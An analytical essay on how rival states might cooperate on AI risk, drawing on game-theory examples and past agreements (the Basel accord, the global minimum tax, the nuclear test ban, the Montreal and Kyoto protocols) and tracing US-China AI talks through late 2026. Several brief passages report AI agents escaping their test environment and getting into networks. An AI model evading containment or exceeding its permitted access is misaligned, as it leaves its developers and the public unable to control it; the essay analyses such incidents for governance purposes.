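Rich countries raise far more tax from wages than from company profits. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, these countries could lose tax revenue, especially since companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move themselves. The companies' owners would gain, and so would low-tax countries that attract the profits.

One proposed remedy is to tax automation. Suppose states A and B each host automated businesses worth $100 billion, and each considers a yearly tax of 10%. If only one state adopts the tax, $40 billion of its business moves to the other. Each $1 billion of business also brings its host state $300 million a year in wages and other taxes.

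If A taxes alone, it collects 6 from the 60 that stays and loses 12 in wages and other taxes on the 40 that leaves. It ends up 6 worse off, and B gains 12. If both tax, nothing moves and each collects 10.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither taxes | 0 | 0 |
| Only A taxes | −6 | +12 |
| Only B taxes | +12 | −6 |
| Both tax | +10 | +10 |

Both states prefer a joint tax to none, but each does 2 better by staying out while the other taxes. This looks just like the prisoner's dilemma over safety tests, though it depends on how easily business moves. If only 20 left, A would collect 8 and lose 6, so it would gain by taxing alone. If a third state also stayed out, business might leave both A and B.

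The table also leaves out the people who pay the tax. Suppose the shareholders of all these businesses live in A, the leading state, and can't pass the tax on. When both states tax, A's shareholders pay 20 and A's government gets 10 of it, so A as a country is 10 worse off and B is 10 better off. The tax transfers money from the leading state to the lagging one instead of benefiting both, and A would probably refuse. A tax could also discourage automation that would have made both countries richer.

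A joint tax can stop states from undercutting each other, but it won't necessarily benefit every state. The more of the AI industry the leading state's citizens own, the less they stand to gain from other countries' taxes on it.

### Competition to regulate least

States may also compete by relaxing their rules. If one state requires expensive safety tests, a developer can threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere. The state that gets the data centre gains investment, and the developer saves money.

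When states compete to regulate least, dropping a rule endangers other countries if the rule prevented a shared harm, such as the escape of a dangerous AI agent. If the rule mainly protected a local company from competition, most people benefit when it is dropped. Competition to regulate least is therefore a reason states fail to prevent shared harms, rather than a separate harm.

A state's rule can also work without other states joining if it applies to sales rather than to the developer's location. The EU AI Act covers providers who sell in the EU wherever they are based, so a company cannot escape it by moving its offices. This works best for a state with a large market, because developers may stay away from a small lagging one. Even a state with a large market can't use sales rules to stop an accident in a foreign laboratory before the product goes on sale.

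### Do labour markets and AI governance fail for the same reasons?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that workers' long hours and the AI race have the same underlying structure. The preliminary working paper, which he wrote with AI assistance, calls this structure a "structural tragedy" and defines it by five conditions:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
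- Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all held back.
- Nobody can effectively enforce an agreement to hold back.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he expected. Dasdan attributes this to competition, which pushes a firm whose workers become more productive to make more goods rather than cut their hours.

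In a simple example, two equal firms share a market where customers spend 100 in total. Each firm pays for 10 hours of labour at 1 an hour, and a new technology doubles what workers make in an hour. If both firms cut their hours to 5, each makes the same amount as before and earns 50 − 5 = 45. If both keep the old hours and double their output, they still split the market and earn only 50 − 10 = 40. But if only one doubles its output, it takes two thirds of the sales and earns about 57, while its rival earns about 28. Each firm earns more by doubling its output whatever the other does, so both do. Dasdan sees AI developers in the same position, since each speeds up for fear of falling behind and all end up in more danger.

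The comparison is flawed because it treats lost market share as an externality and leaves out the customers. In the example, customers get twice as many goods for the same 100. They could buy the old quantity for 50, so they are at least 50 better off. The firms lose a total of 10 by expanding, and the workers give up 10 hours of leisure, worth another 10 if an hour is worth 1. Society therefore gains at least 30. Dasdan puts consumers outside his scope and notes that they are largely the same people as the workers, but that overlap is a good reason to count their gains. An agreement among firms to hold back output would be a cartel.

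In his model, firms also save the cost of the hours they cut while workers keep their full pay. If that cost is mostly wages, firms can't save it and still pay workers in full.

No customers gain in this way from an AI catastrophe, so the fourth condition is more convincing there, but the third is less convincing. Roussel and colleagues found that a state may prefer to pause when its rival pauses, if the catastrophe is bad enough. Dasdan uses bank runs as an example, but a depositor has little reason to rush to the bank unless others are doing so. That makes a bank run more like a trust dilemma, which reassurance can solve. Deposit insurance largely stopped runs by ordinary savers because they no longer had to fear a rush by others.

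Dasdan also scores each condition from 10 to 10,000 and combines the scores into a "Tragedy Index". Advanced AI gets 3,981, about four times the 1,000 he gives both nuclear security and climate change, though he describes AI as orders of magnitude harder to govern than either. Today's AI competition also gets about 1,000. The scores are his own judgements, so the index adds little to the argument.

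Dasdan's point about enforcement is stronger. He cites Finnish evidence that exposure to trade drove out factories that paid a large share of their income to workers, which suggests that foreign competition can weaken labour rules at home. He treats European working hours as a partial and costly success that is eroding, but they also show that a country can keep much of a labour rule on its own. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, without any treaty between them. A country cannot protect itself in the same way from an accident in another country's laboratory.

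### The 1988 Basel accord

Bank regulation provides a precedent for a joint rule on a harm that spreads. In the early 1980s, bad loans to Latin America revealed how little capital many large banks had, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The US Congress wanted stricter minimums, but American banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital could lend more cheaply.

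In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard for banks and raised the prospect of applying it to foreign banks in New York and London, which gave other countries good reason to negotiate. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), agreed that international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 in capital for every $100 it lent to companies, but only $4 for most home mortgages and nothing for most rich countries' government bonds. Japan won the right for its banks to count part of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

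The accord dealt with a real externality, because a bank's failure can bring down others abroad. It also involved a transfer. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians mainly wanted to take business away from Japanese banks. The two motives may have reinforced each other, since the transfer gave American banks a reason to accept a rule that cost them money.

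The risk weights also gave banks in many countries the same reason to buy the same assets. A common AI standard could similarly worsen the correlation problem if it pushed every bank towards the same few approved models.

The Basel accord was not a treaty, and each country had to write it into its own rules, so the leading state could choose how much to adopt. American regulators required only the largest banks to follow the 2004 version. In 2023 they proposed rules that would take effect in July 2025 and complete the adoption of the most recent version, but that date passed without a final rule. Still, the United States never abandoned capital requirements, because American depositors and taxpayers would be among the first to pay for an American bank's failure.

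### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, those with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 in a tax haven and pays 5 there. The parent company's home country can collect the missing 10. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect it instead. (Companies can exclude some profits, so the real bill may be lower.)

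The automation tax failed because B gained by staying out, as business moved there to avoid A's tax. Under this design, A can collect the missing tax anyway, so moving saves companies much less, and B might as well collect the money itself. The rule can therefore work even if some states never join.

But the deal could let foreign governments tax American companies' profits, and Congress never adopted it. President Trump declared in January 2025 that it had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a new tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules for collecting missing tax, and Congress dropped the proposed tax on investors. The wider group of countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026, on the grounds that the United States has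 its own minimum taxes. American companies must still pay the local minimum taxes of the countries where they operate.

So the leading state obtained an exemption even though the agreement was designed to work without it. It could do this because other countries wanted access to its investments and it lost little by staying out. The companies most likely to make large profits from AI are American, so a joint automation tax would probably meet the same resistance. A joint rule to prevent financial crashes would be different, because an exempt American bank could still cause a crash that hurt the United States.

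## What have rival states agreed on for other technologies?

The Basel accord and the minimum tax dealt with money. Rival states have also made agreements about physical damage that crosses borders, and some of these worked even during the Cold War. The four agreements below cover nuclear fallout, nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and the climate, and they required very different things of lagging states.

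### The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

When a state explodes a nuclear weapon in the open air, the wind carries radioactive debris abroad. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific produced far more local fallout than expected. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the UN's committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) estimates that 23 fishermen on a Japanese boat received 1.7 to 6 sieverts, mostly on the first day. Without treatment, a dose of four or five sieverts kills about half the people exposed.

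Most people received far less radiation. The average annual dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of what people get from natural sources. But the fallout reached every country, including those without nuclear weapons, and parents learned that their children's milk contained radioactive strontium.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Detectors abroad can pick up an explosion in the open air, but a small underground one is easy to mistake for an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted on-site inspections, which the Soviets strongly opposed, according to the History Channel's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed*. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and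 banned the ones they could detect from outside.

The preamble to the *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) lists ending radioactive contamination as one of the treaty's aims. Article I bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also bans any other nuclear explosion that puts radioactive debris outside the borders of the state responsible. The treaty has no inspection clause, and a party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

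These counts come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table based partly on Swedish defence research:

| Tests | Up to 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet, atmospheric | 436 | 0 |
| US and Soviet, underground | 134 | 1,177 |
| French and Chinese, atmospheric | 4 | 69 |

The superpowers stopped testing in the air but carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The arms race continued, but the shared harm from fallout shrank. UNSCEAR estimates that by the 1990s the average yearly dose from the old tests had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts. Some of that drop came from radioactive decay, but another decade of testing at the 1962 pace would have kept adding fallout.

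### Why France and China refused

France "flatly refused" to take part, *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* reported in Time. China called instead for the complete destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Neither country joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

Relative gains can explain why France and China refused. The United States and the Soviet Union had finished hundreds of atmospheric tests and could continue underground. France had carried out four atmospheric tests and China none. The treaty required the same promise from all four states, but keeping it would have set the lagging states back much more.

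France and China could in principle have tested underground. In a 1964 report described by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, American intelligence analysts concluded that neither geology nor cost would stop a newcomer from doing so. But the switch would have added an estimated $15 million to $20 million to the cost of France's test programme, and China said in 1980 that it still needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground. When American diplomats complained about Chinese fallout in 1976, a Chinese official replied that "the U.S. side has no credentials to raise this question."

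France stopped its atmospheric tests in 1974, after protests from Pacific countries and an adverse ruling by the International Court of Justice. France had asked the United States for help with underground testing in 1973, and President Ford approved some in 1975, partly to keep French tests out of the atmosphere. China asked for similar help in 1980 and hinted that this would let it stop atmospheric testing sooner. Its last atmospheric test was that October, though it isn't clear whether the United States ever helped.

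The United States offered France technology as an inducement, reducing a shared harm by making it easier for another state to develop nuclear weapons. This was an uncomfortable bargain, but the United States could accept it because France was an ally. Offering a close rival the means to develop dangerous AI more safely would be harder.

### Leaks that both sides kept quiet

Underground tests sometimes leaked (known as venting). The treaty banned tests that spread "radioactive debris" abroad, but the negotiators had never discussed what the phrase meant. Soviet officials thought it covered only particles, while American officials thought it covered gases too.

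In January 1965, American detectors picked up debris from a Soviet test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. The worst American leak came in December 1970, when a test called Baneberry sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air and particles reached Canada. The United States then suspended underground tests for six months and improved containment. The Soviet Union spent little on the problem, and an American official counted six leaks there in one year.

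The two governments complained to each other in private. American officials called this a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise leaks, although it may never have been an explicit deal. Neither side wanted publicity to encourage opposition to all nuclear testing. Keeping quiet probably helped protect the treaty, but it also spared the Soviet programme from pressure to clean up. Two governments that want to keep developing AI could be tempted to keep quiet about each other's accidents too.

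Venting from underground nuclear tests closely resembles the escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment in July 2026. In both cases, a developer tried to contain a dangerous test and failed. An AI agreement could allow hazardous tests as long as developers contained them, much as the 1963 treaty allowed underground nuclear explosions.

The comparison fails on detection. Radioactive debris carries physical evidence of its origin, and the United States already ran a worldwide network of detectors. An escaped AI agent may leave only ordinary-looking traffic in server logs. Containment also solves less of the problem for AI, because developers eventually release most of the models they test.

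### The Early Notification Convention (1986)

In May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, the American government acknowledged for the first time that it had secretly protested about venting. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, had exploded on 26 April. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive particles on their shoes.

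Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention on warning each other of nuclear accidents. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the convention entered into force on 27 October, a month after three states had agreed to be bound. More than 120 states have since joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

Not every nuclear accident triggers the duty to notify. Under Article 1, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three conditions must hold:

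- The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. It can belong to the state or to a private company under the state's control.
- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for safety in another state.

The state must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must first report the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must promptly follow with more detail, including the suspected cause, the likely course of the accident, the amount and type of material released, the weather, any radiation measurements and any protective steps outside the site.

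A state only has to send the information it has at the time, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as an excuse not to report. It must also update its reports and keep a contact point available at all hours. Other governments can use the information freely unless the sender marked it as confidential.

The convention's reporting duty covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons. Its list of covered facilities and activities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to cover the reactor in a naval submarine. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents, so reporting a weapons accident is voluntary, although the five nuclear powers of the time said they intended to do so.

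No major power had much reason to refuse. Leading and lagging states took on the same duty, and it brought them little harm beyond embarrassment and some loss of secrecy. States without reactors gave up almost nothing and gained time to hand out iodine tablets or keep cows off contaminated grass.

The convention doesn't oblige anyone to prevent an accident, and its record on warnings is hard to judge because serious accidents have been rare. In autumn 2017, detectors across Europe picked up traces of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the event may not have met the third condition, but the case shows that the condition is weak because the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it matters to anyone else. Parties can take disputes to arbitration or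 the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

An AI version would face a more basic difficulty, because a government can't report an accident that its own companies haven't noticed. The Soviet government knew about Chernobyl within hours, while OpenAI took about two months to learn of the Australian incident. The contents of a warning would also be more sensitive, because a detailed account of how an agent got into a network might help someone else get in, whereas data on a radioactive cloud won't help anyone build a reactor.

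### The Montreal Protocol (1987)

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A molecule does the same damage wherever it is released.

Companies in the United States and Western Europe led the CFC industry, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Developing countries had so far used few CFCs. The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1999, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996.

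Lagging states got more time to comply. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per head each year could postpone the controls for ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". That limit was generous enough that China and India, with about two billion people between them, could have used up to 600,000 tonnes a year. The world used roughly a million tonnes in 1986, and the original cuts would have saved about half of that. If both countries had developed CFC-based industries, they could have cancelled out the whole saving.

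China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that substitutes would cost more. In London in 1990, the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to buy new equipment to use a different gas, the fund pays for the change but not for the factory itself. Rich countries finance the fund, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it.

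The fund's budget for its first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The 1990 amendments also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The protocol also restricted trade with states that hadn't joined. Article 4, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), required parties to stop importing CFCs from those states, and later products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The original wording, which East Germany's law gazette printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), exempted any outsider that the parties found to be in full compliance, so a state could avoid the restrictions by cutting CFCs without joining.

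Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out almost all of the CFCs and related chemicals it covers. According to a 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Why the protocol enforced itself

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties hold without a court or police to enforce them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a treaty has to make states want both to join and to comply, and that this gets harder as the number of states grows.

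To illustrate his argument, suppose the precaution from the first worked example, which costs a state 4, now prevents damage of 3 in each of ten states, including the one that takes it. If all ten take it, each gains 30 − 4 = 26.

Suppose two of them sign a treaty. As before, each gains 2. If one left, the other would stop too rather than continue at a loss, and both would be back at zero, so both stay. But a third state that joined would give up 4 to gain an extra 3, so it does better to stay out and benefit from what the first two do. The treaty therefore never grows beyond two members, and the ten states together gain 52 out of a possible 260.

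The members could threaten to stop their own precautions unless everyone else joined. But stopping would hurt them, so nobody would believe the threat.

Larger treaties can hold in this model if each precaution does less good. If a precaution prevents damage of only 0.6 in each state, seven members have to act together for each to come out better off, and the treaty would collapse if any of them left. But cooperation among all ten states would then be worth only 20 in total. Barrett concludes that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain.

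Trade limits change this result. Go back to the precaution that prevents damage of 3, and suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders. Each trading partner that a state loses costs it 0.5. A state that joins a treaty with *m* members pays a net 1 for the precaution, gains trade with the *m* members and loses trade with the 9 − *m* states still outside. It gains by joining if

0.5 × *m* − 0.5 × (9 − *m*) > 1

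A state does better to stay out until six others have joined, after which all the rest want to join too. Once all ten are members, no state loses any trade because there is nobody left to exclude.

The hard part is getting enough states to join that others follow. The Montreal Protocol helped by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no government had to worry about making cuts almost alone.

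The threat to stop trade with outsiders was also believable, because carrying it out would protect the parties' own industries as well as the ozone layer. If the parties had kept trading freely with outsiders, CFC factories could have moved to states without controls. American and British banks gained in a similar way when Japan accepted the Basel accord. China and India had large home markets and could have lived with some lost exports, so persuading them to join probably took the money as well as the threat.

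The United States, the leading state, also had a simpler reason to cooperate, since it expected to gain far more than it spent. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country cut CFCs, the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by doing so. These figures depend heavily on how economists value lives saved many decades later, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far off. The treaty was therefore needed mainly to bring in other countries.

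Some AI precautions may be this cheap compared with the harm they prevent, especially better containment of agents. In other ways the comparison with AI is weaker:

- **Substitutes.** DuPont could sell other gases to the same customers. There is no safer product that does everything a frontier model does.
- **Producers.** CFCs came from a small number of chemical plants. Frontier models also come from few companies for now, but anyone can copy an open-weight model without building a factory.
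- **Trade.** Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border. It is much harder to stop a download.
- **Speed.** The ozone layer could survive a ten-year delay for countries that used few CFCs. A state that trails the AI frontier by six to eight months would pass through many generations of models in that time.

Cheating could also be detected because it polluted the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away revealed the violation, and nobody has a comparable test for AI.

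### The Kyoto Protocol (1997)

Greenhouse gases also spread through the whole atmosphere, but cutting them affects most of the economy because they come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories in every country.

Before the negotiations in Kyoto, governments had agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments. The justification resembled the one for Montreal: rich countries had produced most of the past emissions and could better afford to cut them. The US Senate objected, voting 95 to 0 in July 1997 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary*, 2007). The institute opposed the protocol, but the vote is undisputed.

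The U.S. Congress resolution rejected any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. It stated that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015. The version in the Congressional Record (1997) also warned of serious harm to the American economy.

The Kyoto Protocol gave the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012 but gave China and India no target. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, reports that President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate because developing countries had not agreed to participate meaningfully. President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

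The exemption for developing countries can't be the only reason the Senate opposed Kyoto, because the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which also let them wait. But Montreal's delay ended after ten years, and its trade limits kept factories from moving to states outside the treaty. Kyoto set no date for developing countries to accept limits, and an American steel company could lose business to a Chinese one that faced none. Even a delay on Montreal's terms would have failed the Senate's test, though, because it required developing countries to accept limits in the same period as developed ones.

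The senators also objected to the cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it benefits of about $12 billion. The benefit estimate is very uncertain and counts only benefits to Americans. But if it is even roughly right, the leading state had little selfish reason to ratify. The exemption made the treaty easier to reject, but adding targets for China might not have been enough to make ratifying worthwhile for the United States.

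Barrett also criticises Kyoto's enforcement. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But it could bargain for an easier target in that period, or leave. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The states that stayed mostly met their targets, partly because industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990 and partly because they could buy credits from abroad. By 2012, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher than in 1990.

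AI is easier to deal with than the climate in some respects. A few companies build the frontier models, and governments wouldn't have to change how every household heats its home. AI accidents have also already begun, while much of the damage from greenhouse gases arrives decades after the emissions. But the politics could be very similar. The Senate would probably oppose an agreement that slowed American developers and left Chinese ones free to catch up, as it opposed the Kyoto Protocol.

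### What separated the successes from the failures

| | Cost to the leading states | What it offered lagging states | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Low, since they could test underground | Less fallout, but no help with testing | Fell sharply |
| Early Notification | Low | Warnings of accidents | Not designed to reduce it |
| Montreal | Low compared with the benefit | Ten years' delay, money and trade | Ozone layer recovering |
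| Kyoto | High compared with the benefit | Exemption with no end date | Emissions kept rising |

The clearest difference between the cases is in the first column, though four cases can't prove a rule. The leading states gave up little compared with what they gained in the three agreements they joined. Participation by the lagging states mattered less consistently. The test ban worked quite well without France and China because the superpowers had caused nearly all of the fallout. The ozone treaty needed China and India because they could have undone the cuts. So a leading state can go ahead without a lagging state if the lagging state's share of the harm is small and likely to stay small.

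The Kyoto Protocol failed because nobody could penalize a state for staying out or leaving. Visible violations certainly helped other treaties, but Kyoto didn't lack visibility, since governments could estimate each other's emissions reasonably well from fuel use.

By these standards, notification of AI accidents and better containment of agents look like the best candidates for agreement. Both would require the leading state to give up little, though violations would be much harder for other states to detect than fallout from a nuclear test. Preventing biological misuse is more like protecting the ozone layer, because every state with a capable developer would need a reason to join. A long pause to prevent loss of control looks more like Kyoto, unless the leading state decides that the danger to itself justifies what it would give up.

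## What have governments agreed on so far?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could lead to a duty to warn. But they have no treaty on AI and have so far exchanged only statements of intent.

### A failed start and a nuclear pledge

President Biden and President Xi discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the talks to export controls. This account seems to come from American participants, and Chinese officials might describe the talks differently.

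Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese found the American worries abstract because they cared more about spreading AI through their economy. But a government that can't buy the chips it wants would probably bring up export controls at any meeting about AI, whatever it thought of the risks.

The two presidents had more success in Peru that November, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much bigger commitment. Under the pledge, an AI system could still help spot incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by making the pledge.

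Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged President Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. He found them uninterested, and the talks lapsed for about a year and a half.

### Talks resume after Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, American officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel. One of them told reporters that the channel's form and formality were "yet to be determined".

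The administration was still unenthusiastic about governing AI with China. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at an American think tank, said at the time that formal talks had almost no support among US policymakers, who saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. According to The Daily Signal, an American news site, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He wanted to build American practices and values into the guardrails and then spread them to the rest of the world.

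The May summit produced promises of more talks but no rules for AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed it for bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two states. But the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators saw this as a sign of American weakness, saying Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

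### The September summit

Officials held the first dialogue in September, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of a round of trade talks, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the dialogue.

The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two sides also hoped to agree on the main risks, and Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) gives out-of-control agents as an example. By contrast, the Chinese delegation had earlier dismissed such risks in Geneva.

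Each government published its own account of the summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which are only a few sentences long:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
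| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |

The American and Chinese statements are identical in substance, which is some evidence that officials negotiated the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using "AI".

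This is probably harmless for now, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI. None of the incidents of 2026 involved superintelligence in the researchers' sense. If the two governments ever write a binding text, they will need a shared definition, or one of them could argue that an ordinary AI agent isn't covered.

Both sides had been suspicious of safety talk only weeks earlier. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Trump still opposed restraint after the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that on the day China published its statement, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to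 China. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the six to eight months that most measurements suggest.

### What the two texts leave open

The texts commit each government to very little, because they leave out nearly everything that would make a warning system work:

- **What triggers a warning.** Neither text defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. These are very different events, and the theft of an American model by a Chinese company would hardly be a shared harm.
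- **What a warning contains.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said what kinds of notification each side would give.
- **Who answers.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't name the people who would staff the channel. A finance ministry could pass on a message, but it would need technical staff to judge one.
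- **What happens next.** The public statements are equally silent on what follows an alert. The state that receives it may want to ask questions, see evidence or have the other side shut a system down.

The White House also gave no date for the channel to start working, as the Greek technology site InfoCom observed.

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents deals with the first three of these points. States took five months after Chernobyl to adopt it, so it's too early to call the AI channel a failure. But so far the channel is only a plan for a hotline, since neither government has accepted a duty to use it.

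The researcher Christopher LaRoche described the most important case in an article quoted by The Straits Times. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. It could offer an explanation over a phone line, but the other government would need evidence to believe it, such as the developer's own logs, and the texts make no arrangement for sharing any.

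### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit group, that the two countries' channel for AI talks should let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the French news agency AFP quoted the same remark about testing.

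The remark about testing goes further than the September texts, because shared testing practices could help prevent accidents. They could also become the standard a treaty needs.

However, the two sides could easily exchange practices and learn nothing new if each describes only tests that its companies already run. Detailed tests for hacking or weapons skills are more useful to a safety team, but they also show a rival what a model can do. Bessent was also describing an American expectation, not something China had promised.

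### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, but he worded it in several ways.

In the broadest version, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times. The last version would rule out very little, since a commander could comply by ordering an attack and then letting a swarm of drones pick its own targets. The broadest version would forbid that, along with some automatic missile defences, which have to react faster than a person can.

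VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the leaders meant. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention military operations. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting.

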